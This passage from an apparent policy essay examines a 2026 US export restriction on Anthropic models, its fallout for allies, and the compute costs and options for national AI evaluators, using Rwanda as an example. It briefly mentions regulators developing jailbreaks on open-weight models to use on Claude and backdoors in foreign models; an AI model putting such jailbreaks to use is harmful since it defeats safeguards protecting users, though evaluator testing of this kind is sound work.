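On 14 June, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier objected that measures such as the US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission also saw the episode as a reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the Commission then opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could not lift the restriction itself.

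Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not now "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who gave the request "zero chance" and American officials who expected any relaxation to apply globally. Britain did not get an exemption, despite its close alliance with Washington and having the institute that knew Anthropic's models best.

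### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies on the list, all in the United States. Lutnick had decided that there were suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

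The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 initially returned only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing it until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

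To settle the dispute, Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the American government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would lend technical staff to the government's testers, share threat reports before publication and reserve computing power for the government's research. The home state's evaluators therefore gained much better access, but Anthropic announced no such terms for importing states.

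The government did not promise to use its power differently next time. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it would send such letters to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). By then, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

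### Would servers in Rwanda have helped?

Fable 5 would almost certainly have stopped on 12 June even if it had been running in a Kigali data centre, because the order bound Anthropic wherever its servers were. American companies that used Fable 5 on servers in Virginia lost it that evening along with everyone else.

The order's wording also reached beyond American territory, covering re-exports and in-country transfers as well as exports. Under the regulations, according to the cybersecurity news site HEAL Security, a re-export sends the model from one foreign country to another, while an in-country transfer passes it on within a single foreign country. If Anthropic had already installed the weights in Kigali, it could therefore have needed a licence to hand them to a Rwandan operator.

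It is less clear whether Anthropic "exports" anything when a model answers a question from abroad. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a hosted model's weights normally stay in the United States, so only access to its abilities crosses the border. A court might decide that the export rules do not cover such access, but a Rwandan clinic could not have waited for the ruling. Hosting the model on a server in Rwanda would have strengthened the government's case, because the weights themselves would have left the United States.

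A Rwandan operator with a working copy and the decryption key could have ignored the order for a while. But it would have risked losing access to American chips and software, and Anthropic is unlikely to give a foreign operator that much control.

The ministry could have kept its screening software running by switching to Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or an open-weight model on local machines. Only the open-weight model would also have remained available under an order covering all American models. Shamir (2026), an analyst at RAND Europe, argues in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the short-term harm to Europe was small because alternatives were good enough for most work. He also notes that few European public services depended on the restricted models yet. That dependence will grow as ministries build more software around such models.

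Domestic compute can therefore keep a service available after a foreign government cuts off its model, but the service would have to use the ministry's open-weight backup.

### How much compute an evaluator needs

Running a model takes far less computing than training one. Processing a token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses, and many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. For example, if an open-weight model uses 100 billion of its trillion weights at a time, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations.

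If the regulator in Kigali runs its 30,000 safeguard trials at 2,000 tokens each, it needs

30,000 × 2,000 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could in theory do this in just over eight hours. In practice, chips are slower when generating text because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of that speed, the trials would take one chip about three and a half days.

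But one chip could not hold the model. At one byte per weight, the weights take up a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The regulator would need at least 13 chips just to store the weights, so it would probably use two servers with eight chips each. These 16 chips could finish the trials in about five hours. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack, at 100 million tokens each, would take them less than four days. Renting the two servers would cost about $420,000 a year, assuming $3 per chip per hour.

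Retraining the model to see whether harmful abilities return takes more memory. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or about 200 of these chips. Light retraining such as LoRA needs far fewer chips, so the regulator could start with that and rent more when needed.

Serving the country takes more computing than testing does, but not much by the standards of AI companies. A million requests a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would occupy about 120 chips on average. To cover busy hours, the country might want 400, which would cost about $10.5 million a year.

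Training a frontier model is another matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated the largest training run it had published by September 2025 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 10,000 chips would need

5 × 10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Finishing in 90 days would take about 160,000 chips. By the time the smaller cluster finished, its model would be several generations out of date.

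Based on these figures, the claim about evaluators would cost the least of the four to act on. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how useful it can be for an evaluator to have its own copy of a model, but CAISI ran that copy on cloud servers. An evaluator needs to control the machines for the length of a test, and renting them may be enough unless the test data are too sensitive or the cloud company's home country might cut off access.

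If the regulator owned chips, it could use them to develop jailbreaks on open-weight models for use on Claude, or to sort through thousands of Claude's replies without sending them to another company. Owning chips would not give it Claude's weights.

### What companies sell as sovereignty

Governments that don't want to assemble this themselves can buy it from companies that advertise "sovereign AI". In July 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues compared the main sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, and reviewed a selection of smaller companies. They mostly included products that the sellers explicitly market in terms of sovereignty. They relied on public information, much of it from the companies, and did not test how well the products work.

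| Seller | What the customer gets | Dependencies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A ready-made data centre, called an AI factory, with chips, software and open-weight models | Nvidia's hardware and software, and American export policy |
| Microsoft, Google and AWS | Stricter control over data, or a separate cloud with local staff or a local operator | The American company's technology and, in many versions, its ownership |
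| OpenAI | Local data centres and services adapted to the country | Closed models that the customer cannot inspect or retrain independently |
| Smaller companies | Local clouds, or models for local languages | Usually imported chips, and often an American open-weight model |

Nvidia and OpenAI offer different things under the same name. Nvidia promises that a country can own its AI, while OpenAI argues that most countries cannot realistically own a leading model and should instead seek access that is well adapted to their needs. Meinhardt and colleagues found Nvidia's AI factories in 25 countries and counted 18 partnerships under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. Six of the partnerships covered only education.

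They conclude that these products often change the form of a country's dependence without ending it. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's system, for example, would have to rewrite much of its code to move to another company's chips. Partnerships can also end early, as when OpenAI chose to shelve Stargate UK, its planned British data-centre project.

Microsoft and AWS have promised to go to court if a government orders them to suspend services in Europe. Customers might still lose the service during the case, since Anthropic had to obey the June order at once even though it disagreed with it. A contract that also kept the service running until the case ended would protect customers better, but an American company may be unable to offer one.

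Stanford HAI, which published the study, discloses that it has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and that one of the four researchers consults for Google. The researchers declare full control over the findings, which are often unflattering to the donors. But their advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers suits those suppliers, so a buyer should check it against other evidence.

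### Managed interdependence

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, similarly considers full independence in AI unrealistic for almost every country. Its February 2026 report on AI sovereignty recommends "managed interdependence" instead. A government would map what it depends on at each layer, from chips and electricity to models and data, then build its own capacity where a failure would hurt most and spread the remaining risk across partners.

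For Rwanda's screening software, this could mean local logs, an open-weight backup in Kigali and contracts with two foreign suppliers. The suppliers should not be exposed to the same risk. Claude and GPT-5.5 come from different companies, but one US government order could cut off both. A model from the French company Mistral would reduce that risk. So would a Chinese open-weight model, but it would add worries about censorship and weak safeguards.

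Managing dependence is cheaper than independence, but the government still has to decide which dependencies to accept. It also has little leverage if the other side doesn't need anything from it, so some people propose using data centres as a bargaining tool.

### Trading data centres for access

Shamir argues that Europe should build data centres quickly and use them to negotiate. Developers are short of compute. In March 2026, Anthropic tightened its limits for paying users at busy times, and by May it had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity. If a developer depended on European data centres, he argues, restricting Europe's access to its models would cost American companies more, so Washington would be less likely to do it.

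A host country could offer a developer land, electricity and quick permits. In return, the developer would reserve part of the site for local users, release its models in the host country as early as it does at home, and let the host's evaluators test them before release. The host should settle these terms before construction, when the developer still needs its permits. After that, the host could threaten to cut the power, but this might hurt local clinics and companies that use the site before it hurts the developer.

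The host also has to be hard to replace. If a site provides 1% of a developer's capacity, the developer can probably manage without it. Alberta is trying to attract data centres that would each draw about a gigawatt, which a developer would find much harder to replace. Rwanda is unlikely to offer anything comparable, but it could give a developer the same Kinyarwanda test questions it might send to AISI, in return for a test account without filters. Iceland similarly provided language data when it became an OpenAI partner.

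One reader of Shamir's essay objected that the June order applied to the company rather than its servers, so Europe could host all of a developer's machines and still lose access. Shamir's argument depends on how much Washington would lose by using its power, not on the servers being out of its reach. But the order is evidence against him, because the government issued it even though it cut off a large American company's best product in its home market. The order's quick reversal is some evidence in his favour, although Anthropic's new classifier and its promises to the government may explain it better.

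The prospect of another order may also make the data centres harder to finance. In *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, Graeme Harrison, who runs a Canadian AI investment fund, expects this to discourage investors from funding the largest training sites outside the United States. Because a contract with the developer can't remove this risk, the host would need a written commitment from the American government, such as a promise to give notice before restricting a model and to exempt hospitals and official testers. No importing state is known to have secured such a commitment.

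### What countries are spending

Current national programmes are large enough for testing and hosting, but few could support a frontier model.

| Programme | Planned or existing scale |
|---|---|
| Canada's national AI strategy, June 2026 | $2.3 billion, or more than $3.5 billion by another account |
| Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, in service since 2025 | 5,448 AI chips, for about £225 million |
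| India's public AI computing programme, late 2025 | About 38,000 chips, spread over several providers |
| EU legislation proposed in June 2026 | Three times today's data-centre capacity within five to seven years; €120 billion of investment in chips by 2035 |

The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* gives the lower Canadian figure. The higher figure appears to be in Canadian dollars, which would explain much of the difference. It includes $1 billion to help companies buy computing power. The European targets, which DigiconAsia reports, cover much more than AI oversight and depend on laws that the EU has yet to pass.

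Isambard-AI would take more than seven years to complete the training run in Epoch AI's estimate if it did nothing else and each of its chips sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. India's chips would take about a year if they were all in one place and as fast as Isambard-AI's, but either programme could run the regulator's 30,000 trials in minutes.

Leicht puts the cost of a joint frontier effort by allied countries at about $500 billion, more than 200 times the lower figure for Canada's whole strategy. Renting 160,000 chips for one 90-day training run would cost only about $1 billion at $3 per chip per hour. But a frontier developer also pays for researchers, experiments, failed runs and the chips that serve its customers, and it has to start on the next model straight away. The four largest American technology companies planned to spend $725 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Spending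 on that scale does not guarantee success. Meta's share was about $125 billion, and Shamir notes that its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the chips are imported, so domestic compute moves the dependence from models to hardware. This is true, but a developer can switch off an API in an evening, whereas chips that Rwanda already owns will normally keep running if the United States stops selling new ones. Rwanda would have a few years before wear and age became a serious problem. It would still need spare parts and security updates, so it should buy extra parts early and choose software that also runs on another company's chips.

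Vendors also have a commercial interest in domestic compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began telling audiences in 2023 that every country needed sovereign AI. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that this business now brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. The need can still be real, and they acknowledge that such projects have given some local developers their first real access to AI chips. But a government should write down what it needs before it talks to vendors, so that a regulator that needs 16 chips doesn't end up buying a national AI factory.

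If every country builds its own facilities, many will be idle much of the time. Ten regulators that each need a testing cluster for five weeks a year could share one and still leave two weeks for maintenance. Shamir suggests pooling purchases as European governments did for the Eurofighter, a jointly developed combat aircraft. Sharing brings back some dependence on another country, because the host could give its own tests priority or refuse a neighbour's. A treaty could guarantee each member its weeks, and each could keep two servers at home for urgent work.

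Local data centres can also be destroyed. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. A customer whose data could not legally leave the country would have had to get an exception during the war before following that advice.

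This objection applies to any data centre near a conflict, including a foreign one that an importing state relies on. Rwanda could store a copy of its open-weight model abroad with the encrypted backup of its logs, and agree in advance to use a partner's chips. The weights are a file, so they are much easier to back up than the machines. A national frontier effort would be harder to protect because it needs many closely connected chips.

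The final objection is that domestic models fall behind. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills, and a small country's own model could easily be further behind. For much public work, this may not matter. A screening model that reads smear results well does not get worse when a foreign company releases a better one, although patients may miss improvements.

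The lag matters more for cybersecurity, because attackers can use the newest models. Shamir reports that Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, considers Europe better off without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their risks. He replies that defenders need such models to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Barring the models from Europe would not stop someone elsewhere from using them against European hospitals. His argument is stronger on this point, and it favours keeping access to foreign models alongside any domestic system.

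### Choosing what to buy

A government with a limited budget has three main options. Their benefits for oversight differ from their benefits for industry.

| | National testing cluster | Hosted foreign inference | National frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical scale | 16 to a few hundred chips | Hundreds of chips for a small country | 100,000 chips or more |
| New evidence about foreign closed models | A little, from attacks developed on open models | Attestation and some operating records, if the contract requires them | Almost none |
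| Deeper access to a model | Full access to open weights | Only what the developer agrees to | Full access to the country's own model |
| Control over use | None, since it does not serve the public | The power to stop the local service | The power to stop the service and change the model |
| If a foreign developer withdraws | Tests of open models continue | The service probably stops | The service continues while the chips last |
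| Main risk | The state buys chips but hires no testers | The state mistakes a local building for control | The model costs too much and falls behind |

A testing cluster adds the most oversight for the money, provided the government also hires people who can use it. Five experienced testers could easily cost more than 16 chips. Rwanda might struggle to recruit them, so it could start by sending two or three people to work at an institute such as AISI while renting machines for particular tests.

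Hosted foreign inference makes sense if the ministry wants it anyway for speed or privacy. The regulator can then ask for registered model versions and the right to run its own tests as part of the deal.

A national frontier model offers the strongest protection against another country's orders, but it is a poor way to oversee foreign models such as Claude or DeepSeek. If Canadians trained their own model, they would learn nothing about a backdoor in an American one. They could stop using the American model, a separate benefit that may be worth the money. A national model also creates a new problem for the regulator, because a government that has spent billions on it may not welcome evidence that it is unsafe.

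Rwanda could sensibly start by buying two servers and using them to test open-weight models during the week and rehearse the clinics' emergency backup at weekends. The rehearsals would show how many cases the backup can handle, where it does worse than Claude and how long the switch takes. If the results are good enough, the ministry can buy the extra chips needed to serve every clinic.
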